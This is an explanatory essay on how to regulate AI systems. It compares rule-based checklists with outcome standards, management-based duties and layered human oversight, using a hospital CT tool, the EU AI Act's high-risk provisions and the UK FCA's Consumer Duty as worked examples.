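# Outcome-based monitoring and layered human oversight as alternatives to rule-based enforcement of AI systems

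## Rules, outcomes and layers of human review

Outcome-based monitoring of AI means continually measuring what a deployed system does to people and acting when the measurements cross a limit. Layered human oversight assigns people to check the same system at several levels. Some review single decisions, others look for patterns across thousands of decisions, and others examine the organisation that runs the system. Both approaches can replace the compliance checklist, a familiar way of enforcing rules on a technology, but more often they supplement it. An assessor using a checklist confirms that each required document, step and control is present. This is inexpensive and predictable, but a system can meet every requirement and still harm people.

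This subject combines two older fields of research. Scholars of regulation have argued for decades about how governments should word requirements for firms, and whether to dictate firms' methods or judge their results. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have studied for about as long why people supervise automation badly in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

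*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works out what human oversight involves using cases such as a hospital that buys an AI tool to analyse CT scans of the head. The tool highlights regions that look like a haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), attaches a probability score and moves suspicious scans up the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan and signs the report. Possible harms include a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and an unnecessary operation.

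### Three ways to word a demand

A regulator who wants fewer missed bleeds has three basic options, which the law professor Cary Coglianese sets out in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.

A prescriptive rule requires a specified step or design, regardless of the result. For example, it might require the vendor to train the tool on scans from at least ten hospitals, or the radiologist to open every flagged scan within fifteen minutes. An outcome standard, which lawyers also call a performance standard, sets a required result and leaves the method to the firm. It might require the hospital to miss no more than two haemorrhages in a hundred. Management-based regulation requires the hospital to run its own process for finding and reducing risks, without specifying the steps or the result. In practice, the hospital writes a plan, watches for problems, trains staff,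 keeps records and revises the plan when it finds a problem. Governments already regulate food safety and the security of chemical plants this way because the sources of danger differ so much between sites.

The names are not settled. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts specific rules with broad principles, and reports that writers have called the principle-based kind "outcome-based", "performance-based" and "management-based" more or less interchangeably. Coglianese separates outcomes from management, and there is good reason to follow him, because a hospital can run an exemplary risk process and still miss bleeds, or stay under a limit on missed bleeds with no written plan.

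A checklist can verify compliance with more than one of these forms. It fits prescriptive rules best, since a required step either happened or did not. It is also easy to apply to management-based duties, where the assessor confirms that the hospital has a risk plan without judging whether the plan is any good. Coglianese himself warns that even if firms take their duties seriously at first, the duties can decay into "rote paperwork exercises over time". He puts the EU's auditing and impact-assessment requirements for AI in the management-based group.

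### Three inspections of one hospital

A checklist assessor would ask the hospital for the tool's medical device certificate, the risk assessment, the training records and the policy that makes a radiologist responsible for every report. Two assessors would probably reach the same answer, and fairly quickly. They might find real failings, such as a department where nobody has the job of watching the tool, but they would not discover that the tool has got worse since the hospital replaced its scanner.

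An outcome auditor examines a system's outputs and effects rather than its paperwork (New York City's bias audits of hiring software are an example). She would draw a sample of past scans, including many that the tool did not flag, have experts establish what each patient had, and count missed bleeds, false alarms and delays, split by scanner and patient group. The expert review is expensive, so there is pressure to use a cheaper measure, such as how often the tool and the radiologist agree, which the hospital may already log. Agreement is a proxy measure, meaning that it stands in for the outcome that matters, and it can mislead badly. People tend to accept automated advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. If the radiologists start doing this, agreement rises but diagnoses do not improve, and may get worse.

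A layered oversight team would look at much of the same evidence as the auditor, but its members work inside the process and can change it. The radiologist can reject a wrong flag the same day, a senior colleague can notice a month later that wrong flags cluster on one scanner, and a compliance officer can insist that the vendor retrain the tool.

### On paper, in the work, on the record

All of this depends on whether the human checks are real. A legal commentary on Mondaq critiques a common statement in AI policies, contracts and vendor responses that a human will review the system's outputs. Its author distinguishes the stated control, the operating control and the evidence that the control operated.

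At the hospital, the stated control is the policy that a radiologist reviews every scan. The operating control is whatever makes the review happen and makes it effective: software that holds back the report until someone signs, enough time per scan, access to the images as well as the score, and freedom to reject the tool's finding without being reprimanded for slowness. The evidence might be a log of overrides, the time each scan stayed open and a record of what the reviewer looked at. A hospital can have any one of the three without the others. For example, a department may review every scan carefully but log nothing. Another may have thousands of signatures from someone who had little time for each item because several hundred were due by the end of the day.

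The commentary proposes tracing any claimed control through eight elements: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. Trigger and timing deserve the most suspicion. The hospital's pre-launch review has little value once the vendor has changed the underlying model, unless the change triggers a new review. A check that comes after the system has acted can detect a mistake and perhaps repair it, but can't prevent it. Auditors have long separated a control's design from its implementation and its operating effectiveness, and a checklist assessor who looks only at the policy has examined only the design.

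### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policies usually describe the human's role with a few phrases. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, take these from 2019 EU guidance and match them to levels of risk. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as the radiologist does when she signs a report. Kandikatla and Radeljić define the term slightly more loosely, as active involvement that guides or corrects outputs in real time. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The hospital's tool works this way when it reorders the queue by itself and a supervisor monitors the result. A *human in command* has final authority over what the system is for and whether it runs, like a hospital board that can restrict the tool to adult patients or switch it off.

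Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend in-the-loop review for medium and high risks and on-the-loop supervision for low ones. In practice, the categories of oversight overlap. Their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, but that researcher could equally be described as in the loop.

Having a human in the loop also guarantees very little. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe automated systems whose designers include a human as a formality, without building anything that enables or respects that person's judgement. They also propose a stricter distinction between *control* and *oversight*. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect and repair failures and improve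 incentives. On that usage, the signing radiologist exercises control and a committee that reads monthly figures exercises oversight, whereas Gaube and colleagues call both overseers. The terminology matters less than Manheim and Homewood's practical point that oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control to operate. For example, a safety officer who sees the tool failing on the new scanner cannot prevent harm without the power to suspend it.

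### The three layers

Gaube and her nineteen co-authors, who come from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, developed their framework at a research seminar in 2025. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, in which an organisation has to assign people to monitor the system and intervene, and train and equip them to do so. They argue that oversight usually needs at least three layers, which for the CT tool are roughly as follows.

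| Layer | People | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | Each scan, the tool's flag and score, any clash with their own reading | Override or ignore the tool, re-read the image, seek a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, reporting times, at weekly or monthly reviews and after incidents | Recalibrate or retrain the tool, change the workflow, restrict or suspend use |
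| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Adverse-event alerts, compliance reports, negligence claims | Order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

The layers exist because some failures are visible from only one layer. A radiologist who sees one odd result cannot know that the tool misses bleeds twice as often in one group of patients. The monthly figures would show it, but they come too late to help the patient being scanned. The layers therefore have to share information, and a radiologist who overrides the tool should also report any pattern they notice upwards. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but their example is an officer who uses patient reports to order retraining, which sounds like the slowest of the three layers.

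They consider oversight effective only to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. Having a reviewer is not enough by itself, so human review is judged by its results, just as the system is.

Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how demanding that is. Suppose the tool gets a fraction *e* of scans wrong, the radiologist corrects a share *c* of those errors, and she wrongly overrides a share *w* of the tool's correct outputs. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, so review helps only if *ec* exceeds (1 − *e*)*w*. If the tool errs on 2% of scans, and the radiologist catches half of those errors but wrongly overrides 1% of the correct results, she removes 1 error per hundred scans and adds 0.98, so the error rate falls only from 2% to 1.98%. This calculation treats all errors alike, but a missed bleed is far worse than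 a false alarm, so a proper evaluation would weight errors by severity and might well favour the reviewer. Either way, evaluators can't learn *c* or *w* from a policy document.

Gaube and colleagues list many reasons why *c* might be low. The overseer may lack the relevant information, fail to notice it or misread it. She may have no authority to act, or no workable action to take. People are poor at watching passively for long periods, and managers who set productivity targets reward quick acceptance. Relying on the tool can also erode the skill she needs to catch its mistakes. When oversight fails, the organisation may blame the overseer for a harm she had no real power to prevent.

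The evidence for the framework is still at an early stage. The paper that proposes it applies its template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnostics, and doing so helped find gaps. In the hiring case, for example, two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. That is a good reason to use the template for planning, but it is not yet known whether hospitals with three working layers harm fewer patients.

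### What an outcome standard needs

Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review that a regulator who judges by results must specify the outcome in a clear form that it can monitor, and must have the capacity to monitor it. Missed haemorrhages are a clear enough outcome to monitor, but standard-setting bodies tend to use words like "fair", "safe" and "explainable", which are too vague until someone specifies how much is required and how to measure it.

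The outcome must also be attributable to the system. A patient with a missed bleed may die because of the tool, the radiologist, a slow ambulance or the bleed itself, and separating these causes requires comparing similar patients with and without the tool. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by setting the standard for the hospital as a whole, which makes the hospital responsible for both the tool and the radiologist. With general-purpose models, the fault may also lie with the developer, the supplier of the training data, the firm that adapted the model or the user.

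Monitoring outcomes also takes time. Suppose the hospital misses one bleed a week and a software update doubles the rate. Counts of rare events vary by chance, by roughly the square root of the expected number. If the auditor would have expected *m* misses by now at the old rate, the update has added about *m* more. This excess reaches two standard deviations when *m* = 2√*m*, or *m* = 4, and three when *m* = 9. The auditor would therefore need about four to nine additional missed bleeds to detect the change, which takes one to two months. At a small hospital that normally misses five a year, detecting the same doubling would take as many additional misses, spread over ten months to nearly two years. These figures assume that every miss is discovered immediately. Waiting for the count to rise makes no sense for a rare and catastrophic harm, because the first case is what the standard was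 meant to prevent.

Firms can cheat even when an outcome is measurable, attributable and prompt. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust during them, but the cars polluted far more on the road. Schuett and colleagues cite the scandal as a stark case of a firm gaming the rules, but it also shows a weakness of outcome standards. The law limited an outcome, exhaust pollution, but regulators measured it under fixed and familiar conditions, so the laboratory figure became a proxy for the quality of the air people breathe. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) expect similar behaviour from AI firms that have to publish test results. Some may invent the numbers, and others may learn to score well without doing as much about the underlying problem. Cheating is harder when measurement continues during ordinary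 use than in a scheduled test, though a firm that supplies its own data can still skew it.

### How far the argument against outcome standards reaches

Coglianese and Crum make a broader case against outcome standards for what they call multifunctional AI, meaning foundation models trained broadly enough to handle many tasks, including some that nobody planned. They compare such a model to a Swiss army knife. A regulator cannot list all its uses, and since harms follow from uses, it cannot list the harms either. On their view, prescriptive rules fail because they presuppose that the regulator knows the right design for every purpose. Outcome standards also fail, because they require someone to name each problem in advance and have a way to test for it. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a model to pass orders to the kitchen, which seems harmless, and then lets the same model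 answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergies. A standard for accurate orders would not cover the risk of a wrong answer about allergies.

They also don't think the other flexible tools are enough on their own. Mandatory disclosure of test results has the same problem of knowing what to test, and legal liability applies only after the harm. They therefore favor management-based regulation. Because the developer knows its product best, the law should require it to investigate likely uses, plan for the risks, check how the plan is working and correct it. Government inspectors or independent auditors should examine the plan and how it is carried out.

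The reply in favour of judging results starts from a concession by Coglianese and Crum. They accept outcome standards for tools that have one or a few functions and outcomes that can be defined and measured, even tools built on a foundation model, provided the use is narrow. The CT tool fits that description almost perfectly. Their argument therefore counts strongly against an outcome standard for a general model as such, but much less against one for a hospital, lender or taxi company that uses a model for one job.

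The management-based alternative also has a difficulty. An inspector who reads a firm's risk plan has to decide whether it works, and it is hard to see how she could do that without looking at what happened to people. Coglianese and Crum want firms to set internal performance standards, which would also require measurement, but the firm would choose the measure. Coglianese reports that management-based rules have led firms in other industries to reduce risks, but that the evidence on their long-term effect is less clear. An outside check on results therefore seems a worthwhile precaution wherever the results can be counted. For a chatbot that will discuss anything, such a check would catch only the harms that people already know to count, so the case for management duties is strongest there.

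Schuett and colleagues consider when regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, should use rules ("do not exceed 70 miles per hour") and when they should use principles ("drive at a reasonable speed"). Rules are easier to verify and cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but create more uncertainty for firms and harder work for regulators. They think a requirement should become a rule when people understand the risk well, when it is clear which behaviour reduces it, and when legal certainty matters a lot. In 2024 they judged that most requirements for frontier AI should begin as principles, under close supervision by regulators and outside experts, and become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators gain skill.

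Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, but Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether this favours rules or principles. A firm with bad incentives will exploit the latitude in a principle, but it will also hunt for loopholes in a rule. Regulators sometimes move from rules towards principles. American nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements, found them burdensome and unable to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, and moved towards principles from the 1990s.

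Schuett and colleagues note that hybrids of these forms are much more common than pure examples, and they advise choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement. The hospital with the CT tool is probably subject to most of the forms at once. It needs a certified device, which comes with prescribed steps. It has its own safety committee and audit schedule, it must report serious incidents, and patients can sue it for negligence. The forms can also support each other. For example, a regulator with too few inspectors can use the incident figures to decide which hospital's risk plan to review first.

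## The EU AI Act and its documented duties

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main example of governing AI through documented duties. Its heaviest duties concern two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which probably includes the hospital's CT tool. The Act splits responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

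A recruitment screener falls under point 4 of Annex III. If a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants and proposes a shortlist, and a supermarket chain buys it to hire shop staff, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

### What the vendor does before the sale

| Duty | What it means for the screener | Result or process |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Look for risks in normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand | Process, with thresholds that the vendor picks |
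| Data governance (Article 10) | Use sufficiently representative data, and look for biases and correct them | Process, plus a required quality of the data |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the tool's design, its testing and the plan for monitoring it after the sale | Process |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the tool so that it records events automatically | Prescribed design feature |
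| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Confirm that the tool complies, sign a declaration and affix the CE mark | Process |
| Registration (Article 49) | Enter the tool in an EU database | Prescribed step |

An assessor could confirm almost everything in this table without learning who was hired. Article 15 comes closer to an outcome standard because it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it does not set a number or specify what the tool should be accurate about. A screening tool trained on past hiring decisions can predict those decisions accurately and still reproduce the prejudices in them.

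The vendor of a recruitment screener carries out its own conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III use "internal control", which involves no notified body (an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess products). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that it developed the tool as the documentation describes.

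The rule for biometric systems, in point 1, is stricter. Their providers must have a notified body assess the system unless they have fully applied harmonised standards, the technical specifications that give firms a recognised way to comply. The Commission can extend outside assessment to tools like the screener, but must first consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm. The Omnibus, a 2026 law that revised the Act, also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online copy still has the earlier wording.

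A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a tool keeps learning after the sale, the resulting changes are exempt as long as the vendor planned and documented them in advance.

### Oversight that someone could use

The provision on human oversight is the best evidence that the Act is more than a checklist. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the vendor must design the screener so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the vendor must enable the chain's recruiters to understand the screener's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its scores correctly and remain aware of automation bias. The recruiters must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular case, and to stop it safely.

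If an applicant received a low score with no explanation and no way to be restored to the shortlist, the vendor would have a serious problem, however good its policy documents were.

It is less clear whether Article 14 requires a result. Its stated aim is a result, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the duty itself concerns what the overseer is able to do. A hiring screener with a working override could comply even if no recruiter ever used the override. The wording on automation bias is weaker still, because a recruiter can be aware of the bias and keep accepting the tool's rankings.

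Article 14 also contains a prescriptive rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

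A second person adds more protection when the two checks are independent. If each checker misses one false match in five, two independent checkers both miss only one in twenty-five. If the second usually defers to the first, both miss close to one in five. The two-person requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and a false match there can deprive someone of their liberty.

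### Duties once the screener is in use

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the supermarket chain's duties. The chain must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the tool. Where it controls the input data, it must keep the data relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

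These duties prescribe processes, except for the duty to suspend the screener, which depends on what the chain observes. If the chain has reason to think that the screener may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the screener and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. This is close to outcome-based monitoring, but nobody has set the limit that would trigger suspension. A chain that never compares shortlisting rates between groups may never have reason to think the screener presents a risk.

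Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the vendor must also actively collect and analyse data on the screener's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this is meant to let providers learn from use and correct problems in time.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act is a process duty that uses outcome data. The data must allow the vendor to evaluate whether the tool still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include accuracy and the control of bias, so the vendor has to look at results, but no particular error rate or gap between groups obliges it to withdraw the tool. *"Intended Purpose" vs. "Effect" Under the EU AI Act*, a commentary published on the blog AI Law Decoded, therefore goes too far in describing Article 72 as "pure effect tracking".

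The blog's case is stronger on two other parts of the Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so good intentions are no defence. Firms must also report serious incidents, and the blog argues that systematic discrimination by a recruitment tool could qualify. But someone has to discover the discrimination first, and a rejected applicant can't see how the tool treated everyone else.

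### A later start and no track record

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as the screener and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The delay is sixteen months for Annex III uses and a year for Annex I products.

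The European Parliament and Council explain the delay in the recitals of their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The standards and the national bodies that would supervise and assess firms were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Parliament and Council nevertheless rejected tying the start date to the availability of standards and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. The duties will therefore start on those dates even if the standards are late again.

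If a standard is missing, a biometric vendor needs an outside assessment, but the screener's vendor would still assess itself, with no agreed benchmark for appropriate accuracy or effective oversight. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the vendor needs a plan.

The Omnibus also softened a duty relevant to oversight. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. The duty therefore requires a process instead of a loosely worded result. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) argues that regulation already assumes people are capable of oversight without providing a way to develop that ability. The paper is theoretical, but the amendment makes this concern more pressing.

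The high-risk regime has no enforcement record because its duties have not started. No authority has fined a vendor for an ineffective override button, and researchers cannot yet compare hiring before and after compliance. Claims that the Act will protect applicants, or that it will produce only paperwork, are therefore predictions.

In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the delay, a practitioner who advises deployers reports repeatedly finding gaps in their evidence of how they use, monitor and log their systems. Some deployers assumed that this was the vendor's job. These are one adviser's impressions of firms that wanted help, so they give only a hint about readiness and don't show how common the gaps are.

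### Reconstructing one decision

The most serious criticism of documented duties is that the supermarket chain's paperwork can't show whether anyone seriously questions the shortlist. The same criticism applied to the hospital's review policy.

Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a test for firms in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. A firm should be able to reconstruct one real AI-influenced decision from its records, within a short period and in a form that an independent reviewer can follow. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows, but the period should depend on the risk.

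Suppose an inspector picks an applicant whom the chain rejected in March. The chain would have to produce four kinds of record:

- the CV as the tool received it, the score, the final decision and any change a recruiter made, all with timestamps
- the version of the model in use that day, its instructions and important settings, and the approvals for any significant changes
- the main information that shaped the score, and where it came from
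- the name of the person responsible for review, the checks that took place, monitoring figures for the period, and the reasons for any later changes to the system

Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm that uses AI to prioritise customer complaints. When asked why one safety complaint received low priority, the firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record that connects the complaint to the tool's output and the final decision. He treats such a failure as a sign of a weak control that the firm should fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

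The drill is harder to fake than a policy and takes few resources, but it checks only a small sample of decisions. If 10% of the chain's decisions lack usable records, twelve monthly drills on random cases have a 72% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹²). If only 1% do, the chance is 11%.

A bigger limitation is that a firm can have perfect records of a worthless review. The drill tests whether the firm can account for a decision, but it provides little evidence of whether the decision was good. An inspector would have good reason to be suspicious if the records showed that a recruiter accepted the score and closed the application eight seconds after opening it. However, a recruiter who spent five minutes and still deferred to the tool would look fine.

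A direct test of oversight must measure its effect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible methods for testing compliance with Article 14, ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. For the screener, a checklist would confirm that recruiters can override a score. An empirical evaluation might insert applications that the tool is known to misjudge, then count how many of these errors recruiters correct and how many good rankings they make worse.

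### Why an auditor still wants the records

Defenders of documentation reply, with good reason, that nobody can audit outcomes without records. Suppose the screener shortlists 20% of applicants from one group and 16% from another. An auditor would need about 740 applicants in each group before that gap reached two standard errors. If the chain receives 50 applicants a month from each group, that means about fifteen months of records. A chain that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum would have destroyed most of the evidence before the pattern became clear.

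The required logs also cover only part of what the auditor needs, because Article 26 refers to logs that the system generates automatically. A recruiter's reasons for an override, or a new employee's performance a year later, may exist only in the chain's other personnel software, if at all. The AI Law Decoded commentary recommends that deployers track who gets shortlisted and hired, why recruiters override the tool, and which applicants complain. A low override rate is as ambiguous as agreement between the radiologist and the CT tool, so the auditor also needs to know what happened to the applicants.

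The auditor must also know which group each applicant belongs to, but EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias. The Omnibus extends this exception to deployers, under the same safeguards, when the processing is strictly necessary. The supermarket chain could therefore use sensitive data to check its own hiring results for bias, which the original exception did not allow. This change may help outcome audits more than several of the documentation duties do.

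### A human's "mere presence"

Britain is outside the Act, but its Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed human review of automated decisions about people in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

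Article 14 covers the first condition fairly well, since it requires that the overseer be able to understand and interpret the output. It has no real equivalent of the second, independence. A recruiter who sees the tool's score before reading the CV may be well informed but no longer independent in the committee's sense.

Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writes in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. He also cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often give people tasks that the evidence suggests they can't perform reliably, and that this can give false reassurance about flawed systems. If Green is right, better information and more independence will help less than the committee hopes,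 and a regulator would still have to check how reviewers perform.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions as part of a wider reform, including an AI bill and a single regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it complains that existing UK law applies mainly when someone deploys a system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. The EU Act, by contrast, puts most of its duties on the provider.

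The UK's data protection regulator was less worried, telling the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

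## UK financial regulators and the choice not to write AI rules

Britain's financial regulators have not written an equivalent of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how banks, insurers and investment firms treat their customers, applies its existing rules to AI. An insurer that answers customers with a language model therefore owes them the same treatment as one that runs a call centre. In a July 2026 statement, the FCA called this a "principles-based, outcomes focussed approach" that relies on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime.

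The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It covers four areas: products and services that suit the people who buy them, prices that represent fair value, communications that customers can understand, and support that meets their needs. Firms must monitor the outcomes customers receive, check whether some groups do worse than others, and deal with the problems they find. *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the Duty could steer firms towards telling customers about their use of AI and making sure it does not discriminate against vulnerable people.

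The Duty is a looser outcome standard than the FCA's description implies, because it sets no numerical targets. Each firm decides what counts as a good outcome for its customers and which figures to use to detect bad ones, and the FCA can disagree later. The Duty therefore falls somewhere between an outcome standard and management-based regulation.

The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the FCA can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A firm also cannot defend itself by saying it bought an AI system from someone else. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA has consistently said that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, vendors or language models.

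When the FCA reviewed its mortgage rules in 2025, some respondents asked for additional rules and guidance on AI, and others worried about how to hold the technology accountable for its advice (Tuahene, 2025, *Consumer Duty and SM&CR already able to manage AI advice risks*). The FCA replied that its existing frameworks could manage the risks.

The FCA does write specific rules when it has identified a specific harm. Since January 2022 it has barred home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new customer. The ban applies whether a person or a model sets the price.

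### A complaints model at an insurer

Suppose a home insurer uses an AI model to handle complaints. A customer complains that the insurer wrongly refused her claim for a burst pipe. The model reads her complaint and the claim file, recommends whether to uphold the complaint, and drafts a reply for an employee to approve. If the customer disagrees with the reply, she can take the case free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can overrule the insurer.

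The Duty doesn't prescribe a list of figures, but the insurer would struggle to show good outcomes without something like this:

| What the insurer needs to know | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Whether decisions are right | Expert re-examination of a random sample of closed complaints; cases where the ombudsman overruled the insurer |
| Whether customers understand the replies | Tests of the letters on a range of customers, including vulnerable ones |
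| Whether customers can get help | Time to a final answer, abandoned complaints, requests for a person and how many succeeded |
| Whether any group does worse | All of the above, split by characteristics such as age, disability and signs of vulnerability |

National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, which summarises guidance that the FCA published in October 2026, describes a firm that used AI to refine its replies to complaints. The firm tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it, and they found it clearer. This is a sensible test, but clearer wording doesn't show that the firm's decisions on the complaints were right.

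Better letters could hide wrong decisions. Suppose the insurer rejects 1,000 complaints a month. Before it introduces the model, 100 of those customers go to the ombudsman, who finds for 30 of them. The model's letters are more persuasive, so only 50 customers go, and the ombudsman finds for 20. Overturned decisions have fallen by a third, which would look good in a report to the board. But the ombudsman now overturns 40% of referred decisions, up from 30%, and nobody knows how many of the other 950 customers accepted a wrong decision.

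If experts re-examine a random sample of 200 of the month's rejections and find 16 wrong, the estimated error rate is 8%, plus or minus about four percentage points. That would mean roughly 40 to 120 wrong rejections a month, at least twice as many as the ombudsman corrected. The review is expensive, and an insurer that chooses its own measures has a reason to prefer the ombudsman count.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can demand the data or require the insurer to pay for a review by an independent expert. It can restrict what the insurer does, which might include banning its use of the model to reject complaints. It can also order compensation, fine the insurer and pursue the responsible executive. However, it is hard for the FCA to know when to ask for more data, because firms send it regular returns on complaints but normally keep the more revealing figures,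 such as the error rate in the random sample, to themselves.

### Live testing under supervision

Through *AI Live Testing* (2025), the FCA also lets some firms try out AI systems on the real market, with tailored support from its regulatory and technical teams as they develop, assess and deploy them. The FCA planned to explore "output-driven validation", which presumably means judging a system by what it produces rather than by how well anyone can explain its workings. The insurer might use the scheme to try its model on a small share of complaints and compare the results with those of its human handlers before using it more widely.

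The live testing scheme is small, with two planned cohorts of roughly five to ten firms, the first of which began in October 2025 (RegAlert, 2025). Participation is voluntary and firms compete for places (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*, 2025). Firms that volunteer to show a regulator their AI are probably more careful than average, so good results among them would be weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Live testing is therefore more a way for the FCA to learn what to measure than a way to supervise the market. When the FCA proposed the scheme, it said a report in spring 2026 would evaluate the scheme's impact (Linklaters, *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*).

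### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the financial regulators, spent almost a year examining whether the regulators should do more about AI. It published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, on 20 January 2026. According to HFW's briefing *AI in financial services*, the Committee was concerned that the regulators were not "doing enough" and were exposing the public and the financial system to harm. The briefing's headline summarises the complaint as a "wait-and-see approach".

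The Committee's proposed remedies were milder than that criticism suggests. According to Linklaters, the Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI. It also recommended that the FCA and the Bank of England run stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks, and that the Treasury bring major AI and cloud suppliers under the "critical third parties" regime, which gives regulators powers over suppliers on which many financial firms depend. All three would leave the existing framework in place, so the dispute was more about how actively regulators should use it than about whether Britain needs an AI Act for finance.

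Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the replies, which appeared on 16 April. The Treasury said existing rules require firms to manage risks from technology, including AI. It was gathering evidence on critical suppliers and expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026. The Bank of England rejected the "wait and see" description. It pointed to its 2023 principles on banks' model risk, which don't single out any technology but include factors relevant to AI. It was also working with foreign authorities to simulate AI agents trading in financial markets and learn when the agents might all buy or sell together and worsen a crisis.

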